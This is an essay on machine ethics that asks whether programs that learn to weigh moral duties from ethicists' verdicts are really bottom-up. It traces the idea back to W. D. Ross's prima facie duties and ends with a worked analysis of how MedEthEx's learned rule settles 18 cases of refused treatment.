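# Is learning to weigh moral duties bottom-up, or a top-down theory in disguise?

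## What top-down, bottom-up and hybrid mean in machine ethics

Machine ethics tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In a top-down approach, designers write a moral theory into the program. In a bottom-up approach, the program learns its moral standards from examples, feedback or experience. Hybrid approaches combine the two. Programs built by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have been hard to classify, because they start from a short list of moral duties and learn, from cases that ethicists have judged, which duty prevails when the duties conflict.

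*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) retells one of the Andersons' examples. A doctor has prescribed a medicine for a particular time of day. Taking it then would make the patient a little more comfortable, but the patient, when reminded, doesn't want it. Three duties bear on whether the reminder system should notify the overseer: to avoid harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons judge that it should not. The program works out a general rule from this verdict and others like it.

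The program learned a rule that nobody wrote by hand. But before it was given any cases, someone had already specified that only harm, benefit and autonomy matter, and that respect for autonomy counts in an action's favour. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to call the system bottom-up.

### Duty levels and rule learning

The duties in such a system are what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty in the situation overrides them. To make them usable by a machine, the designers give each action a whole-number duty level for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. For the medication case, Hooker and Kim suppose that notifying scores 0 on avoiding harm, +1 on doing good and −2 on autonomy, while not notifying scores 0, −1 and +2. Subtracting the levels for notifying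 from those for not notifying gives the duty differentials, 0, −2 and +4. The learner works only from these differentials, so the patient's reasons for refusing are lost unless one of the numbers happens to reflect them.

The learning method is inductive logic programming (ILP), which takes positive and negative examples and searches for an explicit logical rule that covers all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. Each example is a pair of actions, and it is positive if the first action is ethically preferable to the second. The resulting rule is the decision principle. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, note that the method is attractive because the rule is general enough to apply to situations outside the training set, and because people may be able to read it if it is short and its terms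 are clear.

One verdict can fit several rules that disagree about new cases. The medication case gives a positive example, (0, −2, +4), and the same pair in reverse order gives a negative one, (0, +2, −4). The rule "prefer the action whose autonomy differential is at least 1" fits both, and so does the same rule with a threshold of 4. For a new pair of actions at (0, −2, +2), the rule with a threshold of 1 favours the first action and the rule with a threshold of 4 doesn't. Since both rules fit the data, the choice between them depends on the learner's bias, meaning the algorithm's built-in preference among rules that fit the training cases equally well.

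Designers can narrow the gap by assuming dominance, which means that an action preferable in one case is also preferable in any case where every duty favours it at least as much. Dominance settles a new pair at (0, −1, +4) but not one at (0, −2, +2), where autonomy favours the action less strongly than in the case the ethicists judged.

### Three senses of "bottom-up"

The three labels go back to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, credits that paper with the field's first high-level classification, into top-down approaches driven by theory, bottom-up approaches that learn, and hybrids. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes the top-down approach as encoding a particular ethical theory in software and then using it to rank options. Its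 examples of bottom-up strategies are genetic algorithms, learning algorithms and associative learning. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) keeps this division, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

A single program can use both theory and learning, because a theory is a body of moral content and learning is a way of producing software. The 2006 article, for example, lists "a learning model based on prima facie duties" among recent work in the field.

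Misselhorn (2022) observes in *Artificial Moral Agents* that each label joins an ethical view to a style of software design. "Top-down" joins the view that moral capacity consists in applying principles to cases with a design that begins from rules. "Bottom-up" joins the view that morality is not rule-based, which is related to moral particularism, with a design that begins from patterns in data. But these views and designs don't have to be paired this way. For example, the pattern that the Andersons' program finds in data is a principle.

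Once the pairs come apart, "bottom-up" can mean at least three things.

The distinction between top-down and bottom-up can describe whether the moral content came from cases or from a theory that somebody already held. In the medication example, it came from both. Hooker and Kim report that the Andersons took the three duties from the biomedical ethicists Beauchamp and Childress. The ranking of the duties came from the judged cases.

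It can describe justification, meaning what makes the standard correct, if it is correct. One may think that a principle is justified by its agreement with considered judgements about cases, or that it is justified on independent grounds. The Notre Dame review contains a good example of how much the justification can differ from the engineering. The computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya began with judgements about trolley cases (in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one) that are widely shared among diverse populations. They found these judgements consistent with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harm as the means to a good, and wrote that principle into a logic program. The reviewer calls this top-down design, which is right as a description of the software, since the program learns nothing. But the reason for choosing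 this principle over another is that it fits people's judgements about cases.

The terms can also describe the engineering, meaning how much the designers fixed in advance and how much they left for the machine to adjust. Wallach (2007) counts even "the simple act of fine tuning the system" towards a specified goal as bottom-up. By that standard, a program with a hard-coded utilitarian goal is bottom-up if it adjusts its own settings to reach that goal, even though all of its morality comes from an existing ethical theory.

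Authors switch between these senses without saying so. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) define bottom-up as machines learning from observation "without being taught any formal rules". A few lines later they describe it as building systems whose goals may or may not be explicit. The Andersons' program easily meets the second description, but it meets the first only if a list of duties with signs attached doesn't count as a formal rule.

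"Hybrid" is also used loosely. For Misselhorn, a hybrid starts from a predefined framework of moral values and adapts it to particular contexts by learning. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, mean systems that learn some of the information an ethical theory needs, such as the utilities of outcomes, and then apply the theory top-down. Song and Yeung (2022), in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, propose a design in which explicit rules determine the moral decision and machine learning only estimates the quantities the rules require. The learning in such a design need not address any moral question, whereas in the Andersons' systems it settles the most contested one, which is which duty takes priority when duties conflict.

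### How the literature labels the Andersons' systems

This helps explain why the published labels disagree. Chaput and colleagues classify GenEth, the Andersons' later system for drawing principles out of ethicists' judgements, as bottom-up because it learns directly from ethicists' decisions and the result need not be programmed by hand. That is true of the rule GenEth learns, but not of the duties used to describe the cases. Chaput and colleagues define a hybrid as an approach in which agents learn from experience while an existing ethical framework guides them, and that definition would fit GenEth about as well.

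Song and Yeung do call the system a hybrid, because the Andersons code the duties explicitly and leave the ranking to machine learning. This is the most accurate of the labels. However, they also criticize the system for two standard faults of machine learning, and neither criticism holds as stated. They say the parameters behind the ranking of duties are unknown, but ILP produces a rule that people can read. They also warn that the ranking may carry the prejudices of ordinary people, but the Andersons deliberately used ethicists because they thought ordinary people were unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas. Ethicists may have their own prejudices, but that is a separate objection from the one Song and Yeung make.

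Hooker and Kim place the Andersons on the principle-based side of a debate between case-based and principle-based machine ethics. In the same paper they call the approach intuition-based, because ethicists' intuitions serve as its training data. Both labels fit, since the system produces a principle that is justified by intuition. Woodgate and Ajmeri, who sort papers by moral theory, classify a 2014 paper by the Andersons under deontology, the family of theories built on duties and rules, and complain that the paper doesn't specify which kind.

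The Andersons' own statements suggest that their method relies more on theory than the word "learning" implies. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they write that to make ethical decisions computable, one must first settle on an existing ethical theory, or at least an approach to ethical decision-making. Hooker and Kim quote a passage in which the Andersons explain that ethicists supplied the verdicts as well as levels for "the assumed duties within the range stipulated". The duties and the range were therefore set before the learning began.

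Tolmeijer and colleagues ran into the wider difficulty when they tried to classify the whole field. They treated moral theory and technology as separate dimensions, and had two philosophers and a computer scientist assign the theories. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not settle four papers and marked them as ambiguous. They sent their classifications to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or further citations, mostly minor.

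### Eight objections

Critics of top-down design argue that the choice of theory is arbitrary, that rules conflict, that a fixed code adapts poorly to different contexts, and that it is unclear how its terms apply to particular cases.

Song and Yeung argue that an engineer's choice of moral theory is arbitrary. Utilitarian, deontological and virtue theories are all plausible but mutually exclusive, and nobody has convincingly shown that one is better than the rest. Rules can also conflict within a single code. Chaput and colleagues imagine a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military site that protects the country. The rules to save lives and to preserve the defences are compatible in principle, but the drone can follow only one of them here. A priority order would resolve the conflict, but someone would have to choose that order.

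The same authors attribute rigidity to a fixed knowledge base that cannot adapt to an unfamiliar situation or to a change in a society's moral views. They admit that the existing learners are not much better at adapting, because GenEth would probably need a new dataset and retraining if the moral consensus changed.

Dennis and Fisher report a failure from their own work that shows most clearly how a principle can be vague in application. They describe a smart home that has to respond to a fire in the dark while following the principle of double effect, which forbids bad means to good ends. The developers had given people's safety a utility of +10 and the lights being on a utility of −1, because lighting consumes resources. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program counted the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the one plan that would have worked. One repair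 is to treat the consumption as a further effect of the lights being on, which takes it out of the causal chain that leads to safety. But the principle doesn't specify where one consequence ends and the next begins, and the developers could not at first agree on a solution.

Against bottom-up design the standard complaints are opacity, dependence on fallible judges, unreliable extrapolation, and description without justification.

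Misselhorn would confine bottom-up systems to narrow and strictly controlled laboratory conditions because it is hard to predict what they will do and to reconstruct why they did it. This objection is strongest against neural networks. Dennis and Fisher note that when a system learns an explicit set of rules, existing techniques of formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) still apply.

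Hooker and Kim argue that moral judges are fallible. Moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant features of the situation, and they argue that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. The evidence for that second claim is thin because, as they concede in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions. They also argue that where ethicists disagree, the learner has no agreed verdict to learn from, which seems a stronger point. The Andersons answer that machines should not act in such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that declining to choose is also a choice, and Tolmeijer and colleagues agree.

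Extrapolation is unreliable because a feature that made no difference in the training cases may be decisive in the next one. Song and Yeung doubt that any training set could include every morally relevant feature. In Hooker and Kim's example of a problem with scale, a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough with a single shareholder. The arithmetic assumes that the system adds up scores across people, which a rule built from thresholds need not do. But the example does show that a scale chosen for one patient and one small benefit may not make sense in other cases.

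The last objection is that data about moral judgement or behaviour only describe what people think or do, not what is right. Chaput and colleagues raise it against a system by Wu and Lin that rewards a machine for behaving like the average human. Average humans drive too fast and act out of spite. Even careful judgements face a version of this problem because, as Hooker and Kim put it, an intuition is not itself an argument.

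### Five questions

Whether an objection applies to a system depends more on the system's fixed part than on whether it is labelled top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. The fixed part is everything that somebody set before learning started: the duties, the direction in which each counts, the scales and the form of the rule. Asking five questions shows what was fixed and what the machine learned.

1. Who chose the considerations?
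2. Who decided the direction in which each one counts?
3. Who set the scale?
4. Who supplied the verdicts?
5. What settles the cases nobody judged?

In the medication example, the answers to two of these questions come from published work in biomedical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress supply the duties, and Buchanan and Brock supply the verdict. The designers stipulated the range of the scale, and ethicists placed the actions on it. Direction hardly looks like a decision, because calling a consideration "respect for autonomy" already makes it count in favour of an action before any case is considered. People most often skip the fifth question. For a pair of actions at (0, −2, +2), no ethicist has given a verdict and dominance doesn't apply, so the machine's answer depends on which of the rules that fit the existing verdicts its algorithm happens to select.

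## Ross's duties and his denial of a general rule for weighing them

The idea of listing several duties and leaving open which one prevails is best known from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued against two simpler views. Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, allow no exceptions. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought neither view matches what people believe when they reflect on particular situations.

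Ross's main argument against Moore is about a promise. Suppose that keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for the person promised, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and that everything else is equal. On Moore's view, one ought to break the promise. Ross thinks that hardly anyone believes this, and that the gain would have to be much larger to justify breaking it. A utilitarian can reply that breaking promises also damages trust, so the totals are wrong. Ross answers that we can imagine a benefit large enough to slightly outweigh that damage too, and a slight surplus still wouldn't release anyone from a promise. So a promise must count for something apart from the good that comes from keeping it.

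### The list of duties

Ross offers his list "without claiming completeness or finality". It has seven entries:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make when they enter a conversation
- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude: returning services that others have done for one
- justice: bringing about a distribution of happiness in proportion to merit
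- beneficence: improving the condition of other people
- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence: not injuring others

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, reproduce all seven duties. But Ross shortens the list to five a few pages after giving it. He argues that justice and self-improvement both fall under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, because virtue and knowledge are goods wherever they occur, and happiness in proportion to merit is also a good.

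Other familiar duties derive from the basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, combines gratitude for what the state provides, an implicit promise to obey, and the good that laws do. The duty not to lie combines the implicit promise made in conversation with the duty not to injure. McNaughton's *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) gives the example of the card game Cheat, where lying to one's children breaks no promise and arguably does them no harm, so nothing counts against it. An engineer who listed honesty as a separate duty that always counts against lying would get this case wrong.

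Ross calls the items on his list prima facie duties. Keeping a promise, for example, is a prima facie duty because it would be one's actual duty if nothing else about the act mattered morally. The actual duty, which he calls "duty proper", depends on the whole nature of the act. He compares this to gravity, which pulls a body towards several others at once, so that its actual movement depends on all the forces together. A prima facie duty remains even when another outweighs it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels some compunction and owes the other person something for breaking it.

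### A promise against a stranded friend

Anderson and Anderson give an everyday example of conflicting duties. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their overflowing gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend phones to say that her car has broken down some distance away and she needs a lift. She reminds you that you owe her a favour.

Ross would have you find every respect in which each act is prima facie right or wrong, then judge which act has the greater balance of rightness over wrongness. Going to your parents keeps a promise and does them some good, but it leaves your friend stranded and the favour unreturned. Driving to your friend relieves her distress and returns the favour, but it breaks the promise. The Andersons count gratitude only on the friend's side. But McNaughton suggests that a child's duty to honour its parents may rest on gratitude, in which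 case it counts on both sides. So someone has to decide which duties the case involves before weighing them.

The answer depends on the details. Ross thinks that keeping a promise normally comes before helping someone, and that helping takes priority only when the good at stake is very great and the promise is comparatively trivial. If your friend is waiting in a café and water is getting into your parents' house, you should probably go to your parents. If she is alone on a dark road and the gutters can wait until tomorrow, you should probably go to her and make it up to your parents later. Ross has no formula for where the answer changes.

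### Learning the duties from particular acts

Ross's later lecture *The Knowledge of What Is Right*, part of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), begins with a man who helps a blind stranger across a busy street. The man thinks his act right because it relieves somebody's distress. Ross denies that he deduced this from a general principle about relieving distress, partly because people must have judged particular acts before anyone speculated about principles. They saw that an act was right because of some character it had, and later recognized the general principle implied in such judgements. Ross calls this later step "intuitive induction".

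The 1930 book explains the same step with arithmetic. We find that two matches and two more make four, and that the same holds for balls on a wire. On reflection, we see that it is the nature of two and two to make four. In the same way, we see that keeping one particular promise counts in an act's favour, then that keeping another does, and eventually we grasp that keeping any promise does.

So Ross reached his list of duties from cases, though engineers treat it as given. If "bottom-up" describes where moral content came from, the label fits, and at least one philosopher uses it this way. In an endorsement of Audi's *The Intuitionist Ethics of W. D. Ross* (2026), Sonja Rinofner says that Ross combines prima facie duties with "bottom-up moral reasoning".

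Ross says that once people are mature enough and have given a principle enough attention, it is evident "without any need of proof, or of evidence beyond itself". Particular promises lead someone to see the principle, but they aren't evidence for it, just as counting a hundred more matches would not make it more probable that two and two make four. In inductive logic programming, by contrast, a learned rule is supported only by its examples and the learner's bias, and one new verdict can refute it.

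Ross complicates this by also calling the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", comparable to sense-perceptions in natural science. He rejects Moore's theory because it conflicts with them. These convictions include general ones, such as the conviction that promises are binding, so appealing to them is not simply justification by cases. He also thinks some of them are already knowledge, which no theory could overturn. On balance, Ross relies mostly on self-evidence for justification.

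It is doubtful how far reflection on cases can justify a list of basic duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) points out that Ross himself wavered over whether justice is a separate duty or one of the goods that beneficence should promote. Philosophers sympathetic to him have also proposed different lists. David Phillips would drop non-maleficence as a separate duty and explain the special badness of harming by the bad attitude behind it. Others might add a basic duty of truthfulness, or one of equity in distributing scarce resources. If careful people can reflect on much the same cases and reach different lists, the cases alone don't determine the list.

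Ross's list of duties is top-down for a program that starts from it, even if Ross did not reach the list that way. The programmer who types it in gives the machine Ross's conclusions but not the reflection that led to them. In his 1939 lecture, Ross describes people in a position similar to the machine's, who accept moral principles on authority and infer from them which particular acts are right. He adds that someone must first have recognized such a principle on its merits.

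### What Ross says about weighing

Ross holds that the duty not to injure people is more stringent than the duty to benefit them. We don't generally think, for example, that one may kill one person to save another, or rob one person to help a poorer one. He also thinks the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services are quite stringent. Beyond this he sees no general rules for comparing duties, and he quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision "rests with perception".

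McNaughton finds two different ideas in these remarks. If fidelity is simply a separate duty from beneficence, one ought to break a promise only when the extra good this would do outweighs the promise. The same reasoning explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save another. The life gained and the life lost roughly cancel out, so killing would do about zero extra good, and the duty not to harm settles the matter. This explanation doesn't require the duty not to harm to be weightier than beneficence in general.

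The other, stronger idea is that for some promises or harms, *w* may be so great that no amount of good outweighs it. McNaughton doesn't find this attractive for promises, but he thinks there is a case for it when the harm is as serious as killing an innocent child. He finds Ross too brief to tell whether Ross held this view. A programmer would have to choose between the weaker idea, which calls for a rule that trades duties off, and this one, which calls for a rule with an absolute cut-off.

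Ross denies that we are ever certain about our duty in a particular case. Any act has countless effects that nobody can foresee, and most acts are right in some respects and wrong in others. More importantly, he thinks we can't deduce whether an act is right overall from the ways in which it is right and wrong. Even if we knew how far an act would benefit our benefactors and how far it would disadvantage other people, he writes, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that it is right or wrong on the whole. He compares this to judging a poem, where nobody works out its overall beauty by reasoning from its particular beauties and defects. He still thinks that people who reflect are more likely to do their duty than people who act on caprice.

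In the Andersons' design, the ethicist who enters duty levels supplies roughly the information that Ross imagines us having. The decision principle turns those numbers into a conclusion, and so adds to Ross's theory a general rule for weighing duties, which he thought was unavailable.

Ross defines the right act as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which might suggest that duties can be weighed by adding numbers. Adding would work if each duty's level measured how strongly that duty bears on the case compared with the others, but then the person who entered the levels would have done all the weighing, and there would be nothing left to learn. The Andersons' levels instead combine such things as the intensity and duration of a duty's satisfaction or violation and the number of people affected. They can show that a harm is severe, but not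 that it matters more than a given violation of autonomy. The learned rule has to make that comparison, and Ross thought there was no rule for making it.

The verdicts used for training are also the kind of judgement that Ross trusted least. He was confident that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act, but he thought judgements about what to do overall were only probable opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he had this contrast wrong. If a teacher on her way to meet a student sees a child drowning in a pond, she can be as sure that she should save the child as she is of any prima facie duty. This helps the Andersons, who train on cases where ethicists agree. But the cases with the most confident verdicts are often those where people least need a rule.

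Ross might have accepted a modest version of the Andersons' rule. In his 1939 lecture, he gives considerable weight to *media axiomata*, or middle principles, which are working rules about types of act that sum up the experience of many generations. He thinks that anyone who lightly ignores them is setting a very narrow experience against a very wide one. A rule about one kind of medical dilemma could likewise serve as serious evidence about the next case. But Ross says that in the last resort we must use our own judgement, whereas the Andersons want the rule to give the answer.

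### The Andersons' case for a decision procedure

Anderson and colleagues want an ethical theory to be consistent, complete and practical, and to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argue that without a decision procedure, Ross's theory can fail all four requirements.

The weakest charge against Ross is that his theory is inconsistent because one duty can make an action right while another makes the same action wrong. For Ross, though, the action is only prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another, which is no more contradictory than two forces acting on one body. He would contradict himself only if he held that the same act both was and was not one's duty proper.

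They have a stronger case on completeness and practicality. Someone who consults Ross about the gutters learns what to consider but not what to do. Ross can reply that there is still a right answer and that reflection improves the chance of finding it, but he can't offer a method that reliably produces it.

Their most practical worry is rationalization. If intuition decides, people can do what they like and then claim that the duty on their side was the most important. Someone who hates cleaning gutters, for example, will tend to judge a friend's breakdown to be very pressing. A rule learned in advance from ethicists would help, because they have no stake in the outcome. But the temptation would remain, since the person could still describe the promise as minor and the friend's distress as serious when entering the duty levels.

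Anderson and Anderson add that telling a machine to use intuition does not help it. This seems to be their best argument, but it concerns what a programmer can implement, and it would hold even if Ross were right that there is no general rule for weighing duties.

They take their remedy from the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed generalizing from intuitions about cases, testing the result on further cases, and revising it where it fails. Rawls also criticized Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his complaint that a theory with several principles and no criteria for weighing them is "but half a conception".

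### Replies on Ross's behalf

Ross anticipated the objection and replied that his rivals were no better off. Moore recognizes several kinds of good, so he has to decide whether a certain amount of knowledge is better than a certain amount of pleasure, and he too can rely only on opinion. That is a fair answer to Moore, but it doesn't answer the Andersons, who accept Ross's view that there are several duties and want to add the general rule for weighing them that it lacks.

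Rawls ranks basic rights above the distribution of social benefits, with no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, since a massive benefit to the worst-off people might justify a trivial violation of somebody's rights. Any strict ranking of duties will face the same problem. A rule learned by a program can avoid it by making priority depend on degree, so that a severe harm overrides a slight violation of autonomy but a slight harm does not.

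McNaughton denies that Ross's duties are unsystematic, since Euclid's geometry is a system even though its five axioms don't reduce to one. He also thinks Ross offers more guidance than critics usually allow. On his reading, some duties are generally weightier than others, though the facts of a case may make the lighter one prevail.

Robert Audi reads Ross differently. In a 1993 article that McNaughton quotes, Audi says Ross seems committed to the view that generalizations about which duties are stronger carry no independent evidential weight when duties conflict. If McNaughton is right, Ross allows rough default priorities, and a machine that learns to weigh duties could be seen as refining them. But if Audi is right, a rule abstracted from past verdicts would not by itself be even weak evidence about the next conflict.

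Philip Stratton-Lake interprets prima facie duties as moral reasons for or against an act. That makes Ross's lack of a decision procedure less surprising, since a list of the reasons that can bear on a choice need not determine the right choice in every case. People who want a verdict will still find this unsatisfying, but the interpretation suggests that the Andersons are extending Ross's theory rather than correcting a mistake in it.

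### From Ross's list to four principles of medical ethics

In their work on medical dilemmas, the Andersons used a descendant of Ross's list, the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress propose in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979): respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Anderson and colleagues describe these as three of Ross's duties plus respect for autonomy, which reflects a move away from paternalism in medicine. They chose the book partly because four duties are easier to manage than seven and because ethicists agree more often about medical cases than about other areas of applied ethics.

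The change is larger than this description suggests, because the four principles leave out fidelity, reparation and gratitude. Ross relied on these duties most heavily against Moore, because they depend on what has already happened between particular people. It would be hard even to describe the conflict over the gutters without them. The meaning of justice also changes, from happiness in proportion to merit in Ross to the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs in Beauchamp and Childress.

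Beauchamp and Childress offer two ways to handle conflicts between principles, specifying and balancing. Specifying a principle means spelling out when and to whom it applies, so that "respect autonomy" might become "accept a competent patient's informed refusal". Some conflicts disappear once the principles are specific enough. The rest require balancing, which means judging which principle is weightier in the case at hand. They say that anyone who overrides a principle should have better reasons for acting on the other one, a realistic prospect of success and no morally preferable alternative, and should infringe the overridden principle as little as possible. These conditions make it harder to rationalize, but they don't rank the principles or determine a verdict from a description of the case.

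### The five questions asked of Ross

Ross chose the considerations by reflecting on his own convictions and on what he took other people to believe. He appeals sometimes to the "plain man" and sometimes to the "best people", and these groups may disagree.

Each of Ross's duties fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act, as respect for autonomy does in the medication example. Ross thinks that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, even when another duty outweighs it. Moral particularists deny this and hold that the same feature can count for one act and against another.

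Ross does not provide a numerical scale. He assumes that goodness comes in definite amounts, but he says that we cannot assign exact measures to it with any confidence. He uses the figures of 1,000 and 1,001 units as a simplification for the sake of argument. The Andersons added the whole-number duty levels.

In Ross's account, the person who faces the choice supplies the verdict after studying the situation as fully as possible. This verdict is a considered opinion and never knowledge.

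On Ross's view, someone has to look afresh at each case that nobody has judged. Ross has no algorithm and so no learner's bias, but he also offers no method for a machine that must act without a person to consult. His theory seems to support only one form of extrapolation, dominance: if the balance of duties favours an act in one case, it should still favour that act in a new case where no duty favours it less. That inference is safe only if his list of duties includes every duty that bears on the new case, and he never claimed that it was complete.

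## How MedEthEx learned a rule about refused treatment

MedEthEx is a program that advises health care workers on one kind of dilemma, which arises when a competent adult patient refuses a treatment they have recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind, but may not force the treatment on the patient. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) present the program as an implementation of Beauchamp and Childress's principles and as a first step towards machines that can deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way.

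The program learned from four judged cases and then gave a verdict in all 18 cases that its scales can describe. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, published the same year, Anderson and colleagues say this result supports their approach. How much support the result gives depends on where the other 14 verdicts came from.

The team started with an adviser for practical reasons. An adviser can cover a narrow range of situations, and its user can supply the facts. It can also leave the decision to the user where ethicists disagree.

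### Three duties and their scales

The dilemma involves non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Anderson and colleagues left out the fourth principle, justice, but hoped to add it later and find out how much bioethicists agree about it.

In MedEthEx, the duty levels have a specific meaning for each duty. For non-maleficence, an action scores −2 if it will probably cause the patient severe harm that someone could have prevented, and +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm. For beneficence, an action scores +2 if it will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and −2 if the other action would probably have done so. Scores of −1 and +1 stand for smaller harms and improvements, and 0 means that no such harm or improvement is at stake.

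The autonomy scale has only three levels. Trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if she believes it isn't. The designers left out 0 because the dilemma always involves autonomy, and −2 because nobody forces treatment on the patient.

The two actions have opposite scores on harm and benefit. If trying again scores +2 for preventing harm, for example, accepting the refusal scores −2. So three facts are enough to describe a case: the harm at stake (0, 1 or 2), the benefit at stake (0, 1 or 2), and whether the patient's autonomy is full or partial. These combine to give the 18 cases (3 × 3 × 2).

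### From a user's answers to duty levels

During training, an ethicist enters the levels directly, choosing one of five descriptions, from "very satisfied" to "very violated", for each action and each duty. She then says which action is right. A doctor who consults the finished program instead answers questions, and the program works out the levels from her answers.

For each duty, the interface contains a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The doctor starts at a question, and each answer takes her either to another question or to a final state, which is a duty level or a request for more information.

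The questions about autonomy must cover three requirements. The patient must understand his condition and the likely consequences of going without treatment. He must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money. He must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that are likely to change over time. A simple automaton could prompt the doctor for these one after another. Accepting the patient's refusal would score +2 if he met all three requirements and +1 if he failed any of them. If the doctor didn't know whether he understood the consequences, the automaton would prompt her to find out.

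Once the program has the levels, it applies the learned rule by resolution, an automatic method of proving theorems, to find out whether one action is preferable to the other. Deciding whether a fear is irrational or a harm is severe takes judgement, and that happens before the program applies the rule. The designers built the program's automata from what ethicists know about the dilemma, so the program did not learn them from cases.

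### The four training cases

Anderson and colleagues based their verdicts on Buchanan and Brock's book *Deciding for Others* (1989) and on the judgment of their team's ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus.

In the infection case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. The antibiotic is almost certain to cure his infection, and without it he will probably die. The doctor should still accept his decision, because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

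In the rumour case, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a medicine that could only relieve some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous because it rests on false information, but the medicine would help so little that the doctor should accept his refusal.

In the chemotherapy case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The doctor should try again to change his mind.

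In the facial growth case, a patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a very large benign growth from his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and it has damaged his career and social life. His doctor believes he is refusing out of depression and that the operation could transform his life, so she should try again to persuade him.

| Case | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Autonomy | Right action | Duty differentials (harm, benefit, autonomy) |
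|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 2 | 2 | full | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Rumour | 0 | 1 | partial | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | 1 | 1 | partial | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Facial growth | 0 | 2 | partial | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

In the infection case, for example, accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the three duties, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives differentials of −4, −4 and +3. The negative examples are the same four pairs in reverse order, with every sign changed.

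### The learned rule

The program learned four clauses, and one action is preferable to another if at least one of the clauses is true of the pair:

- the autonomy differential is at least 3
- the harm differential is at least −1, the benefit differential at least −3 and the autonomy differential at least −1
- the harm differential is at least 1 and the autonomy differential at least −2
- the benefit differential is at least 3 and the autonomy differential at least −2

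Anderson and colleagues list a minimum differential for every duty in every clause, but many of these minimums are −4, the lowest possible value, so they exclude nothing.

The program built each clause around one training case and made the clause as general as it could without covering a negative example. In the clause for the rumour case, the minimum of −1 on harm excludes the reversed chemotherapy case, where the harm differential is −2. The minimum of −3 on benefit excludes the reversed facial growth case, at −4, and the minimum of −1 on autonomy excludes the reversed rumour case, at −2. The program applies the clause to every case within those limits until somebody gives it a contrary verdict.

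In words, the rule is that the professional should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or the loss of a large benefit. Otherwise, she should accept it. A doctor could memorize this rule and apply it without the program, and an ethicist who disagreed could say exactly which part she thought was wrong.

### What decided the 18 verdicts

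Anderson and colleagues do not sort the 18 verdicts by what decided them. The count given here comes from simple arithmetic on the levels they published.

Ethicists supplied four of the verdicts, and 12 more follow from those by dominance. In the infection case, the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even though the harm and benefit at stake are both at their maximum. In the other eight cases with full autonomy, the reasons for trying again are weaker, so she should accept the refusal too. The rumour case similarly settles the case where autonomy is partial and nothing is at stake. The chemotherapy case settles three more where autonomy is partial, harm and benefit are both at least 1, and at least one of them is above 1.

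That leaves two cases, which the learner's bias decided. They appear in the table of the nine cases with partial autonomy.

| | Benefit 0 | Benefit 1 | Benefit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm 0** | accept (dominance) | accept (ethicists) | try again (ethicists) |
| **Harm 1** | try again (learner's bias) | try again (ethicists) | try again (dominance) |
| **Harm 2** | try again (learner's bias) | try again (dominance) | try again (dominance) |

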